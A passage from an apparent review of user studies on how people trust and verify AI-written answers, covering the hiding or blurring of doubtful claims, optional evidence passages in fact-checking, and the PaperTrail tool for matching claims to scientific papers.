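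Another approach is to mark or remove the doubtful parts of an answer. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-written answers in five forms: unchanged, with the doubtful parts highlighted, with the reliable parts highlighted, with the doubtful parts cut, or with the doubtful parts made vague. In one vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more when it cut the doubtful parts or made them vague, and they rated the quality of those answers about as highly.

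The study measured trust and people's opinions of the answers, so it can't be compared with the other two experiments on accuracy, time or over-reliance. The extra trust may have been deserved, since human annotators had identified the doubtful parts. A real product would have to estimate which parts were doubtful, and some errors would remain in an answer that now looked cleaner. Vague wording also makes a claim harder to check. A reader can look up a move to Paris in 1950, but a move to "another country" gives them much less to search for.

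People read evidence when it is close at hand and checking is their task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which each AI verdict came with two passages that people could reveal with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. A far smaller share opened links in the experiments on citations, but those participants had other tasks to do.

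Even professionals may not act on their doubts about an AI answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an AI answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches them to evidence in the papers, and marks those without support. In a test, 26 researchers edited AI-written text with this tool and with one that showed ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less after using the more detailed tool, but they didn't change significantly more of its text. They had limited time, and some found the extra information cluttered.
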